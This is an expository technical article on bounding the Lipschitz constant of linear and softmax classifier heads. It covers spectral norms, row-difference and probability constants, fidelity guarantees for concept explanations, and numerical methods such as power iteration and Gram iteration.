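# Bounding the Lipschitz constant of linear and shallow classifier heads with spectral norms

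## What is the Lipschitz constant of a classifier head, and why does an explanation need it?

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, and it predicts the class with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores through a chain of layers, which can be split at any point. The layers before the split form the encoder h, which turns an input x into a list of numbers called the latent vector z. The layers after the split form the classifier head g, which turns z into class scores. The whole classifier is f(x) = g(h(x)).

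The Lipschitz constant of the head is a number that limits how far the class scores can move for a given change in z. Explanations need it because many of them replace z with a simplified copy, built from a few patterns that a person might recognise, and the copy is rarely exact. Multiplying the size of the copying error by the constant gives a limit on the error in the scores.

### A ResNet-50 cut before its last layer

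*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the ResNet family of image classifiers. In the 50-layer version, for example, the last convolutional stage outputs a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. The network averages over the grid to get one list of 2,048 numbers. A fully connected layer then multiplies this list by a matrix and adds one constant per class, producing 1,000 scores for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. In the original design, a softmax then rescales the scores into probabilities. The PyTorch version, in *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, has no softmax and returns the raw scores, or logits.

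Suppose we cut the network just before that fully connected layer. Then z has 2,048 entries and the head is g(z) = Wz + b, where W is a matrix with 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns and b is a vector of 1,000 constants. This is the simplest kind of head, and it contains 2,049,000 of the network's 25,557,032 parameters, about 8%. It is usually called a linear head, although adding b makes it an affine map.

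The network can be cut at different points. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) cut a ResNet-50 both after the averaging and just before it, and the head is linear in both cases. An even earlier cut leaves hidden layers in the head, which makes its Lipschitz constant much harder to determine.

### The Lipschitz constant and the spectral norm

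Write ‖v‖ for the Euclidean length of a vector v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, give the standard definition. A function g is Lipschitz continuous if some number L satisfies

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L ‖z − z′‖ for every pair of points z and z′,

and the Lipschitz constant of g is the smallest L for which this is true. The name honours the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who wrote down a version of the inequality in an 1864 study of Fourier series, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, recount.

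The function g(t) = 3 · max(0, t) is flat for negative t and has slope 3 for positive t. Moving t from 1 to 2 changes the output by 3, while moving it from −2 to −1 leaves the output unchanged. Moving t from −1 to 1 changes the output by 3 over a distance of 2, a ratio of 1.5. No pair of points gives a ratio above 3, so the Lipschitz constant is 3. It would still be 3 if nearly all the data fell on the flat side, because the definition covers all pairs of points, not just those in the data. Some functions, such as t², have no Lipschitz constant because they get steeper without limit.

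For a matrix W the corresponding quantity is the spectral norm, ‖W‖, the most that W can stretch any vector. In symbols it is the largest possible value of ‖Wv‖ / ‖v‖, and it equals the largest singular value of W. Consider the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1):

- The vector (1, 1) has length √2 ≈ 1.41. The matrix sends it to (4, 0), of length 4, so the stretch is about 2.83.
- The vector (1, −1) has the same length. The matrix sends it to (0, −2), of length 2, so the stretch is about 1.41.

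The two singular values are √8 and √2, and the spectral norm is the larger one, √8 ≈ 2.83. It is greater than any entry of the matrix, so you cannot find it by looking for the largest weight.

For a linear head g(z) = Wz + b, the bias b cancels when we subtract two outputs, so g(z) − g(z′) = W(z − z′). The Lipschitz constant of the head is therefore the spectral norm of W.

### Upper bounds and lower estimates

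For most other heads, we can't expect to compute the constant exactly. Scaman and Virmaux proved that the exact computation is NP-hard, so no efficient method works for every case unless P = NP. This is true even for networks with just two linear layers and one layer of ReLU activations, max(0, t), between them. In practice people approximate the constant, and it matters a great deal whether they do so from above or from below.

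An upper bound is a number U that is provably at least as large as L. A lower estimate can be found by sampling many pairs of points, computing the ratio of output movement to input movement for each, and keeping the largest. One can also sample gradients, because the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function with a single output on a convex domain is the supremum of its gradient's length over that domain (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). The largest gradient length in a sample can never exceed that supremum and is usually smaller.

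The small matrix above shows the difference. Testing it only along the two coordinate axes gives an estimate of about 2.24, because it maps both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to vectors of length √5. This estimate is not an upper bound, since an error of length 1 in the direction of (1, 1) moves the output by 2.83. The square root of the sum of the squared entries is never below the spectral norm. Here it is √10 ≈ 3.16, so no error of length 1 can move the output by more than 3.16, though this bound is looser than necessary. The tightness ratio is the true quantity divided by its bound, here 2.83 / 3.16 ≈ 0.89. A ratio of 1 means that the bound is attained, and smaller values mean that it is looser.

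If U ≥ L, the output moves by at most L times the error, which is at most U times the error, so a limit computed with U always holds. A number below L gives no such guarantee. More samples can raise the estimate towards L, but no finite number of them proves that it has reached L. Brau and colleagues likewise point out that testing some known cases gives no guarantee about the others.

Gradients sampled at a finite set of points can underestimate the Lipschitz constant, so they don't give an upper bound on it. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, raised this objection to CLEVER, a robustness score based on gradients at random points, writing that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample was a function shaped like a fine staircase, which is flat almost everywhere, so random sampling finds only zero slopes.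 *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also rules out using local estimates of the constant directly in certification, and *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) accepts that approximations from automatic differentiation have practical uses but not that they are strict upper bounds. Lower estimates are still useful alongside an upper bound. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) brackets the unknown constant between a value from a finite sample and the product of the layers' own constants, and the width of the bracket limits how loose the upper bound can be.

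### How a concept explanation replaces the latent vector

Feature attribution, the older way to explain an image classifier's prediction, gives every pixel a score and shows the scores as a heat map. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) notes the complaint that a heat map shows where the important part of the image is but not what it is. Concept explanations are meant to show what it is by describing z as a mixture of a few recurring patterns, which a person can look at and name, for example "fur" or "wheel".

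Fel and colleagues showed that several methods for finding such patterns solve versions of one problem, which is to find a small set of directions whose weighted sums approximate many latent vectors. The methods differ in how they constrain the directions and weights. K-means clustering represents each vector by one direction, the centre of its cluster. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be perpendicular. Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) forbids negative numbers, so concepts can add up but not cancel. A sparse autoencoder computes the weights with a small neural network and keeps most of them at zero.

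Kůr and colleagues express all of these as a concept autoencoder, in which an encoder E turns the latent vector z into k concept coefficients and a decoder D turns the coefficients back into a rebuilt latent vector, ẑ = D(E(z)). In their experiments k was 5, 25 or 50, while z had 2,048 entries at the cut before the last layer, so the compression has to lose information. When Fel and colleagues tried PCA, NMF and k-means on the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, with 16,000 images for each of ten ImageNet classes, the relative reconstruction errors were 0.54, 0.57 and 0.66, where 0 means a perfect copy.

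To measure a concept's contribution, one changes its coefficient, for example to zero, decodes the result, runs the head and records the change in score. Because the head receives the decoder's output, the contributions describe the rebuilt model f_A(x) = g(D(E(h(x)))) rather than the classifier f. When the two give different scores, the contributions explain a prediction that f did not make.

Reconstructing an image's latent vector can change the classifier's prediction. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly, reconstructed their latent vectors, and ran the classifier head on the reconstructions. With CRAFT, an NMF-based method, only 40% of the images in the class "train" kept their correct label.

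Bhusal and colleagues argue from the case of linear heads that a low reconstruction error does not limit how much the predictions can change. If the reconstruction error is δ, the scores change by Wδ, and because the weights in W can be arbitrarily large, a tiny δ can produce a huge change. They therefore add a second term to the training objective that penalises disagreement between the original prediction and the one made from the reconstruction.

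The direction of the error also matters. The 2 × 2 matrix can serve as a head with two latent entries and two classes. Errors of (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.3) have the same length, about 0.42, but the first moves the scores by 1.2 and the second by 0.6.

But the argument doesn't fully support its conclusion, because it shows only that reconstruction error alone gives no control over the head's output when the head can be any function. A trained classifier's head has fixed weights and a finite Lipschitz constant that we can compute or bound.

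### From reconstruction error to output error

Kůr and colleagues turn that observation into a theorem. Fix a collection of inputs, or more generally a probability distribution over them. The reconstruction error, RE, is the root mean squared distance between z and ẑ: square the distance for each input, average, and take the square root. The fidelity error, FE, is the same kind of average for the outputs, the root mean squared distance between f(x) and f_A(x). If the head has Lipschitz constant L, then

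FE ≤ L × RE.

For every input x, the definition of L gives ‖f(x) − f_A(x)‖ = ‖g(z) − g(ẑ)‖ ≤ L ‖z − ẑ‖. Squaring both sides, averaging over the inputs and taking the square root proves the claim.

The proof makes few assumptions. The concept encoder and decoder can be linear or nonlinear, and it doesn't matter how they were trained or how well. The proof still works if an upper bound U replaces L, but it fails with a lower estimate because the first line would no longer hold for every input. When the reconstruction is perfect, no constant is needed because ẑ = z makes the two outputs identical.

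Suppose, for illustration, that L = 4 and RE = 0.5. The output error FE is then at most 4 × 0.5 = 2, in the units of the class scores. This limit applies to the length of the vector of errors across all class scores, averaged over inputs. A single image can have a larger error. If its latent vector is reconstructed with an error of 1.5, its limit is 4 × 1.5 = 6. A sampled estimate of 3 for L would have given a limit on FE of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, when the real value could be 2.

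The tightness ratio of the guarantee is FE / (L × RE). If the measured FE in this example were 0.6, the ratio would be 0.3. Kůr and colleagues found a ratio of about a quarter on a ResNet-50 cut before its last layer. Even so, no constant smaller than L would be safe for all errors. For the 2 × 2 head, any error along (1, 1) makes FE exactly equal to L × RE.

For a given autoencoder and set of images, it is better to measure FE directly, by running the head on z and ẑ and comparing the outputs, than to bound it. The inequality is useful because it also covers reconstructions that nobody has produced yet. It bounds the output error of every possible reconstruction with a given reconstruction error, which gives a reason to train concept autoencoders on reconstruction.

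It cannot show that the concepts mean anything to people. Kůr and colleagues state that their guarantees concern recovery of the output and that the meaning of concepts needs a separate evaluation. For example, if 25 concept directions from PCA are rotated among themselves, each new direction is an arbitrary blend of the old ones. Every individual concept changes, but the rebuilt vector ẑ stays exactly the same, and so do RE and FE. Similarly, in the comparison by Fel and colleagues, PCA gave the most accurate copies, yet they judged the concepts from NMF to be particularly interpretable.

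## What is the exact constant of a linear head?

The Lipschitz constant of a linear head g(z) = Wz + b is the spectral norm of W, which limits how far the whole vector of class scores can move as z changes. Explanations often concern something narrower, such as the score of one class, the gap between two classes, or the predicted probabilities. Each of these has its own constant, which we can also compute from W and which can be several times smaller than a limit derived from the spectral norm.

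A head with two latent entries and two classes shows the differences. Let W have rows (3, 1) and (3, −1), and let b be zero. The scores are then 3z₁ + z₂ and 3z₁ − z₂, so a change in z₁ moves both scores by the same amount, while a change in z₂ moves them in opposite directions.

### Why the spectral norm is exact

A reconstruction error δ = ẑ − z changes the scores by Wδ, so the constant is the largest possible value of ‖Wδ‖ / ‖δ‖.

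We can find it with the singular value decomposition, which every matrix has. It consists of perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, … of length 1 (the right singular vectors), perpendicular output directions u₁, u₂, … of length 1, and singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. The matrix sends each vᵢ to σᵢuᵢ. Now write the error as δ = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …. By Pythagoras,

‖δ‖² = c₁² + c₂² + … and ‖Wδ‖² = σ₁²c₁² + σ₂²c₂² + ….

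Replacing every σᵢ by the largest one, σ₁, cannot decrease the second sum, so ‖Wδ‖ ≤ σ₁‖δ‖. If the error δ lies along v₁, then ‖Wδ‖ = σ₁‖δ‖, so no smaller constant would work.

In the example, W sends (1, 0) to (3, 3), which has length √18 ≈ 4.24, and (0, 1) to (1, −1), which has length √2 ≈ 1.41. The inputs are perpendicular and so are the outputs, so these two lengths are the singular values. The constant is the larger one, √18, and errors along (1, 0) are the worst.

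The ratio depends only on the direction of δ, not on its length or on z, so we can't lower the constant by looking only near the data, as we sometimes can for a curved function. The constant also stays the same if we allow only latent vectors with no negative entries, such as those of a ResNet-50, which are averages of ReLU outputs. From any point whose entries are all positive, a short enough step along v₁ keeps them positive.

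Only knowledge about the direction of the errors can lower the constant. PCA provides this knowledge because its reconstruction errors are always perpendicular to the directions it keeps. If PCA kept only the direction (1, 0) in the example, every error would be a multiple of (0, 1), and 1.41 would be a valid constant for them. Sparse autoencoders and NMF don't restrict their errors this way in general.

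### One score, or the gap between two

The score of class i is wᵢ · z + bᵢ, where wᵢ is the i-th row of W. An error δ in z changes the score by wᵢ · δ, which is at most ‖wᵢ‖ ‖δ‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when δ points along wᵢ. The Lipschitz constant of this score is therefore ‖wᵢ‖. Kůr and colleagues use this constant for explanations of a single class score, such as those of ICE, a concept method based on NMF.

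Both rows in the example have length √10 ≈ 3.16, while the score vector's Lipschitz constant is 4.24. No row's length exceeds the spectral norm, but with K classes the spectral norm can be up to √K times the length of the longest row, a factor of about 32 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Row lengths are also easier to compute because they need only a sum of squares, while the spectral norm of a large matrix needs an algorithm that can slightly underestimate it.

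The gap between the scores of classes i and j is (wᵢ − wⱼ) · z + bᵢ − bⱼ. By the same argument, the gap's Lipschitz constant is the length of the row difference, ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖. In the example, the row difference is (0, 2), so the constant is 2.

The literature on robustness often uses a different constant for the gap, √2 times the constant of the whole score vector. Luo and colleagues and Brau and colleagues both present it. For a linear head, the change in the gap is the dot product of Wδ with a vector that has 1 in position i, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so the gap changes by at most √2 ‖W‖ ‖δ‖. The rule is useful for deep networks, where we often only have a bound on the constant for the whole output.

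In the example, the √2 rule gives 1.41 × 4.24 = 6, three times the true constant. The rule would be exact only if the worst error raised one score and lowered the other by the same amount. Here the worst error, along (1, 0), raises both scores by 3 and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

Brau and colleagues also mention a tighter method, from Hein and Andriushchenko, which uses the largest gradient of the difference between two scores. That gradient varies from point to point in a nonlinear network, so its maximum is hard to find, but in a linear head it is wᵢ − wⱼ everywhere, and the method takes only one subtraction and one sum of squares.

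### Subtracting the mean row

We can remove some of this slack while still using a spectral norm. Subtracting the same vector from every row of W changes every score by the same amount, so the gaps between scores stay the same. The probabilities don't change either, because softmax depends only on those gaps. Subtracting the mean of the rows gives the smallest spectral norm that any such subtraction can achieve.

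Subtracting the mean row removes the score vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). This never makes the vector longer, so centring never increases the spectral norm. Centring gives the same result even if we first subtract some other common row, so no other choice of row gives a smaller norm.

In the example, centring subtracts the mean row (3, 0) and leaves the rows (0, 1) and (0, −1). The spectral norm falls from 4.24 to √2 ≈ 1.41, so the √2 rule now gives √2 × √2 = 2, the exact constant for the gap. With two classes, the rule is always exact after centring, because the centred rows are equal and opposite.

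With more classes, centring can leave most of the slack. Suppose 500 of 1,000 classes have the row (0, 1) and the other 500 have (0, −1). The mean row is already zero and the spectral norm is √1000 ≈ 31.6, so the √2 rule gives about 44.7, although no two rows differ by more than 2. The spectral norm is large because a unit error can move all 1,000 scores by 1 each, which has little to do with the gap between any two of them. For gaps, it is better to compute the row differences directly.

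Centring also changes the individual class scores. This is harmless if the explanation concerns the predicted class or the probabilities, but a guarantee computed from the centred matrix does not apply to a class's original score.

### When the prediction cannot change

Row differences give an exact condition for a reconstruction to keep the predicted class. Let c be the class predicted from z. For each rival class j, let mⱼ be the score of c minus the score of j. After an error δ, this gap is mⱼ + (w_c − wⱼ) · δ, which is at least

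mⱼ − ‖w_c − wⱼ‖ ‖δ‖.

If this is positive for every rival, c still has the highest score and the prediction stays the same. Equivalently, the prediction cannot change if ‖δ‖ is smaller than the smallest ratio mⱼ / ‖w_c − wⱼ‖, which we can call the radius of the latent vector.

At z = (1, 1) the example head gives the scores 4 and 2. The margin is 2 and the row difference has length 2, so the radius is 1. The √2 rule would allow errors only up to 2 / 6 ≈ 0.33. No larger radius than 1 is possible, because the error (0, −1) moves z to (1, 0), where both scores are 3. In general, mⱼ / ‖w_c − wⱼ‖ is the Euclidean distance from a point to the plane on which classes c and j tie. Brau and colleagues refer to this closed form when they describe linear classifiers as trivially certifiable.

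The condition has to hold for every rival, and the runner-up is not always the one that matters. Add a third class with the row (−5, 1) and take z = (0.5, 1.5). The scores are 3, 0 and −1:

- The second class trails by 3. Its row differs from the first by 2, so its ratio is 1.5.
- The third class trails by 4, but its row differs from the first by 8, so its ratio is only 0.5.

The error (−0.5, 0) gives the first and third classes the same score, 1.5, and lowers the second class's score to −1.5. Checking only the runner-up would have wrongly allowed errors up to 1.5. For an ImageNet head, a full check takes 999 ratios per image, but the row differences need to be computed only once.

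The size of the error in the scores is a poor guide to whether the prediction changes. In the earlier two-class head at z = (1, 1), the error (0.9, 0) moves the score vector by 3.82 but leaves the prediction and its margin unchanged. The error (0, −1.1) moves the score vector by only 1.56, but the scores become 2.9 and 3.1 and the prediction flips. So a small fidelity error on the rebuilt model's scores does not by itself rule out changed predictions, which were the problem in the FACE experiment.

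RE is an average over images, so it can't certify any single prediction, but it can limit the share of predictions that change. For any threshold t, the fraction of images with a latent error above t is at most RE² / t², because otherwise the mean squared error would exceed RE². An image's prediction can change only if its radius is at most t or its error is above t. If RE is 0.5 and 90% of the images have a radius above 2, at most 10% + 0.25 / 4 ≈ 16% of the predictions can change.

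Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable but does not show that it is correct, and that a wrong prediction with a large margin gets a large radius.

### Probabilities

Softmax turns scores s₁, …, s_K into probabilities pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)). Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that its Lipschitz constant is ½ in every ℓp norm, including the Euclidean norm. Yudin and colleagues (2025) had already shown that ½ is an upper bound in the Euclidean case. Nair lists nine papers published between 2017 and 2024 that assumed a constant of 1, which is valid but twice as large as necessary.

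For the Euclidean norm, Luo and colleagues give a short proof:

1. The derivative of softmax is the matrix J = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal. For a vector v of length 1, vᵀJv is the variance of the entries of v when entry i has probability pᵢ.
2. J is symmetric and these variances are never negative, so the spectral norm of J is the largest variance that any such v can give.
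3. A quantity confined to an interval of width r has variance at most r² / 4. Two entries of a vector of length 1 differ by at most √2, so the variance is at most 2 / 4 = ½.

The variance equals ½ when two classes have probability ½ each and v is 1/√2 for one and −1/√2 for the other. With two classes, softmax gives these probabilities when the scores are equal. With more classes, it can only get arbitrarily close to them because every class keeps a positive probability, but the constant is still ½.

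Nair also reports that Xu and colleagues (2022) gave a constant of ¼, which is too small to be an upper bound. Moving two scores from (0, 0) to (0.1, −0.1), a step of length 0.141, changes the probabilities from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.55, 0.45), a step of length 0.070. The ratio is 0.498. The value ¼ is correct for the sigmoid, which gives the probability of the first of two classes from the gap s₁ − s₂. But the gap can move √2 times as far as the score vector, and the pair of probabilities moves √2 times as far as either one alone, so the constant from scores to probabilities is ¼ × √2 × √2 = ½.

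For a linear layer followed by softmax, the simplest bound multiplies their Lipschitz constants. In the example this gives ½ × 4.24 = 2.12, or 4.24 with the older softmax constant of 1. Both bounds are much too large, because an error along (1, 0) raises the scores equally and does not change the probabilities. The probability of the first class depends only on the gap 2z₂, so it changes at most ¼ × 2 = 0.5 times as fast as z₂. The probability of the second class changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant for the pair is therefore √2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71, a third of 2.12.

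Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, derive a general formula in an appendix to their work on distribution shift. If D is the length of the largest difference between two rows of W, the constant is

D / (2√2).

With D = 2, D / (2√2) is 0.71, as it should be. To derive this bound, let v = Wu be the change in the scores for a latent step u of length 1, and let r be the gap between the largest and smallest entries of v. The probabilities change at a rate of ‖Jv‖, where J is the softmax Jacobian, and ‖Jv‖² ≤ ‖J‖ · vᵀJv. Since ‖J‖ is at most ½ and vᵀJv is a variance of at most r² / 4, ‖Jv‖ ≤ r / (2√2). No step of length 1 can make r larger than D, so ‖Jv‖ ≤ D / (2√2).

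Chen and Xia state that this formula is exact, but it is exact only for two classes, or for more classes if the rows are affinely independent, meaning that no row lies in the flat space spanned by the others (three rows must not lie on one line, four must not lie in one plane, and so on). Otherwise it is an upper bound, because their proof takes the worst case over all probability vectors and some heads cannot produce all of them.

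For a head with the four rows (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the formula gives 1, because the largest row difference, between opposite corners, has length 2√2. The true constant is 0.71. To reach 1, the head would have to split nearly all the probability between two opposite corners, such as (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but wherever those two classes have equal scores, one of the other two scores at least as high. A head with K classes and d latent entries can have affinely independent rows only if K is at most d + 1. The ImageNet head of a ResNet-50, with 1,000 classes and 2,048 entries, meets this requirement. The formula always gives a valid upper bound, which is never larger than half the spectral norm of the centred matrix.

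Two related constants limit how fast the probabilities can change. When the change is measured by the sum of its absolute values, Chen and Xia obtain D / 2, which is 1 in the example. For the probability of a single class, the gradient is p_c(1 − p_c) times a weighted average of the row differences w_c − wⱼ. Since p_c(1 − p_c) is at most ¼, the constant is at most a quarter of the largest of those differences, or 0.5 in the example.

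### Heads that average over the image first

If we cut a ResNet-50 before its averaging step, the latent vector covers S = 49 locations and has 100,352 numbers. The head is still linear, and its matrix contains S copies of W side by side, each divided by S. This multiplies the lengths of the rows, the lengths of the row differences, and the spectral norm by √S / S = 1/√S. With S = 49, every constant above shrinks by a factor of 7.

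| Quantity | Constant without averaging | Example | Example, averaged over 49 locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | ‖W‖ | 4.24 | 0.61 |
| One score | ‖wᵢ‖ | 3.16 | 0.45 |
| Gap between two scores | ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ | 2.00 | 0.29 |
| All probabilities | at most D / (2√2) | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Probability of one class | at most D / 4 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

For the score vector, Kůr and colleagues show that the worst-case error is identical at every location and points along the top right-singular vector of W. In the example, an error of (1, 0) at all 49 locations has a total length of 7 and moves the scores by 4.24, a ratio of 0.61. If an error of the same total length is at a single location, averaging divides it by 49 and the scores move by only 0.61, a ratio of 0.09.

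The smaller constants do not make the guarantees stronger, because the errors on the grid are larger. Suppose that the error is (0.5, 0) at every location. The error on the grid has length 3.5, so the limit on the scores is 0.61 × 3.5 ≈ 2.12. Averaging first gives an error of length 0.5 and the same limit, 4.24 × 0.5 ≈ 2.12. If the errors differ between locations, the grid gives a larger limit than averaging first. For example, when 24 locations have the error (0.5, 0), 24 have (−0.5, 0) and one has none, the limit from the grid is still about 2.10, although the errors cancel in the average and the scores do not change. When the individual errors are available, it is therefore better to average them over the locations before applying ‖W‖, which gives a valid limit that is never larger than the one from the grid.

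## When is a computed spectral norm a true upper bound?

The guarantee FE ≤ L × RE requires L to be at least ‖W‖. For a large matrix, a program can only approximate ‖W‖, and the most popular method underestimates it.

The matrix W = diag(2, 1) makes the methods easy to compare because its singular values are 2 and 1, so its spectral norm is 2.

### Singular value decomposition

Numerical libraries compute a singular value decomposition (SVD) in two stages. The first multiplies W on both sides by reflections, which do not change its singular values, until nonzero entries remain only on the diagonal and next to it. The second repeats a fast step that shrinks the entries next to the diagonal. These soon become negligible, leaving the singular values on the diagonal.

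Delattre (2025) notes in *On the Stability of Neural Networks in Deep Learning* that the number of operations in an SVD of a p × q matrix, with q the shorter side, grows as pq². For a head with 1,000 classes and 2,048 latent entries, this is about 2 billion operations times a small constant, which a laptop can do in seconds. Delattre considers the SVD too computationally demanding for large matrices on graphics processors, but that matters mostly in training, where the norm must be recomputed after every change in the weights. Explaining a finished classifier requires computing the norm only once.

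The computed value is extremely close to ‖W‖, but rounding can put it on either side. Rump (2011), in *Verified Bounds for Singular Values, in Particular for the Spectral Norm*, shows how to turn it into a proven bound. Let V be the computed matrix of right singular vectors and let B = WV. If V were exact, BᵀB would be a diagonal matrix containing the squared singular values. In practice it is a diagonal matrix D plus a small remainder E, and VᵀV differs from the identity matrix by some small amount α, measured in the spectral norm. Then

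‖W‖ ≤ √((largest entry of D + ‖E‖) / (1 − α)).

Crude bounds on ‖E‖ and α are enough because both are tiny. Rump computes these bounds with interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for every number.

### Power iteration

Power iteration looks for the direction that W stretches most:

1. Choose a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Wv. Its length is the current estimate of ‖W‖.
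3. Replace v by WᵀWv, rescale it to length 1, and go back to step 2.

Each round multiplies the component of v along the i-th right singular vector by σᵢ², so the top component grows relative to the rest. For W = diag(2, 1) and the start vector (1, 1)/√2, the first estimate is √2.5 ≈ 1.581. The next two vectors point along (4, 1) and (16, 1), and their estimates are 1.955 and 1.997.

These estimates approach 2 but never exceed it, because each is the factor by which W stretches one particular vector, and ‖W‖ is the largest such factor over all vectors. Power iteration therefore gives a lower bound on ‖W‖ and cannot by itself certify an upper bound. Brau and colleagues point out that stopping early makes the certified radius in a robustness certificate too large, because the certificate divides by L.

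Some published upper bounds rely on power iteration, which can underestimate a spectral norm. Scaman and Virmaux present their AutoLip algorithm as an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, but they suggest computing the spectral norms it needs with the power method. Delattre tested a method by Singla and Feizi that also uses power iteration, inside a formula meant to give an upper bound. For one convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, it returned 2.03, below the reference value of 2.05. The reference also came from power iteration, so the true norm was, if anything, higher.

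Power iteration converges slowly when the top two singular values are close. Each round multiplies the component along the second singular direction, relative to the component along the first, by (σ₂/σ₁)², and the shortfall in the estimate is eventually multiplied by (σ₂/σ₁)⁴ per round. For diag(2, 1), the shortfall shrinks by a factor of 16 per round. Cutting it by a factor of 1,000 takes about 3 rounds when σ₂/σ₁ is 0.5, about 170 when it is 0.99 and about 1,700 when it is 0.999. When the ratio is close to 1, the remaining error is usually small because a mixture of the top two directions has a stretch between σ₂ and σ₁, but even a 1% shortfall invalidates the guarantee.

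A power iteration estimate that has stopped changing may still be far from ‖W‖. Starting from a vector along (0.001, 1), the estimates for diag(2, 1) are 1.0000, 1.0000, 1.0004, 1.006, 1.088, 1.592 and 1.957. A program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.001 would return 1.0000, half the true value. Starting from exactly (0, 1), the estimate would stay at 1. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) gives this failure as one reason not to build a certifier on power iteration.

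Checking that v satisfies the equation for a singular vector doesn't help either, because (0, 1) satisfies it exactly, with singular value 1. As Rump explains, a small residual proves that some singular value is near the estimate, but not that this singular value is the largest.

Spectral normalisation, a training method that divides W by its estimated norm, usually runs one round of power iteration per training step. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) describes it as storing vectors u and v between steps, updating each once, and using uᵀWv as the norm. This works well if the weights change slowly, but the stored vectors can lag behind the weights, and the size of the resulting error can't be determined from the estimate alone. Any error makes the estimate too low, because uᵀWv cannot exceed ‖W‖ when u and v have length 1. For example, one round on diag(2,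 1) starting from u = (1, 1)/√2 gives 1.844, while the true norm is 2. Dividing by 1.844 leaves a matrix of norm 1.085 instead of 1, so a head trained this way still needs a separate upper bound.

### The Frobenius norm and Gram iteration

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, is the simplest upper bound and takes one pass through the weights to compute. It equals √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), so it cannot be smaller than σ₁. For diag(2, 1), it is √5 ≈ 2.236, while σ₁ = 2.

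The Frobenius norm equals the spectral norm when W has only one nonzero singular value, and overestimates it most when all the singular values are equal. With 1,000 classes, it can be up to √1000 ≈ 31.6 times too large. In the networks studied in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), it was 4 to 16 times too large for each hidden layer.

Gram iteration reduces this slack by making the largest singular value dominate before it takes the Frobenius norm. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) introduced it for neural networks. It has three steps:

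1. Start with A₀ = W.
2. In round k, compute Aₖ = Aₖ₋₁ᵀAₖ₋₁. This squares every singular value.
3. After n rounds, take the Frobenius norm of Aₙ and then its 2ⁿ-th root (n square roots).

The result is an upper bound after any number of rounds, because the spectral norm of Aₙ is exactly ‖W‖ raised to the power 2ⁿ, the Frobenius norm of Aₙ is at least as large, and taking the 2ⁿ-th root preserves the inequality. For diag(2, 1), the first two rounds give diag(4, 1) and diag(16, 1), whose Frobenius norms are √17 and √257. Taking the square root of the first and the fourth root of the second gives bounds of 2.031 and 2.001 on the true norm, which is 2.

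| Rounds | Power iteration | True value | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2 | 2.001 |

Gram iteration generally converges much faster than power iteration because it squares the whole matrix each round. Ten rounds produce the 512th power of WᵀW, which would take power iteration 512 rounds to apply. If σ₂ is smaller than σ₁, the overshoot after n rounds is roughly proportional to (σ₂/σ₁)^m / m, where m = 2ⁿ⁺¹, so the number of correct digits about doubles each round. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) calls this quadratic convergence, and Delattre's thesis corrects it to slightly slower than quadratic.

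When σ₁ = σ₂, the error only halves in each round. But if W has r nonzero singular values, the bound is at most r^(1/m) times too large, because the Frobenius norm sums r terms, none larger than the first. Here m = 2^(t+1) after t rounds. With r = 1,000, this factor is 31.6 at the start, 1.11 after five rounds and 1.0034 after ten. Ten rounds therefore guarantee a bound within 0.4% of σ₁ for any head with 1,000 classes. Power iteration has no such guarantee for an arbitrary start vector.

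Delattre compared the methods on 100 random matrices of size 2000 × 1000, close to the size of an ImageNet head. Gram iteration always converged in fewer than 15 rounds, while power iteration needed at least 90 and sometimes 5,000. Random matrices are a hard case for power iteration because their largest singular values lie close together, but a trained head may have a wider gap between them.

In practice the program has to rescale the matrix in every round. For diag(2, 1), the largest entry after ten rounds would be 2¹⁰²⁴, just too large for a standard 64-bit floating-point number. Programs usually divide each Aₖ by its Frobenius norm and multiply the factors back in at the end. Without that last step, the result is not an upper bound.

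### Proving that an estimate is large enough

Rump describes another way to get an upper bound. The method increases the power-iteration value slightly to get a candidate c, then tests whether the matrix c²I − WᵀW is positive semidefinite (has no negative eigenvalues). If it is, no singular value of W exceeds c, so c is a proven upper bound.

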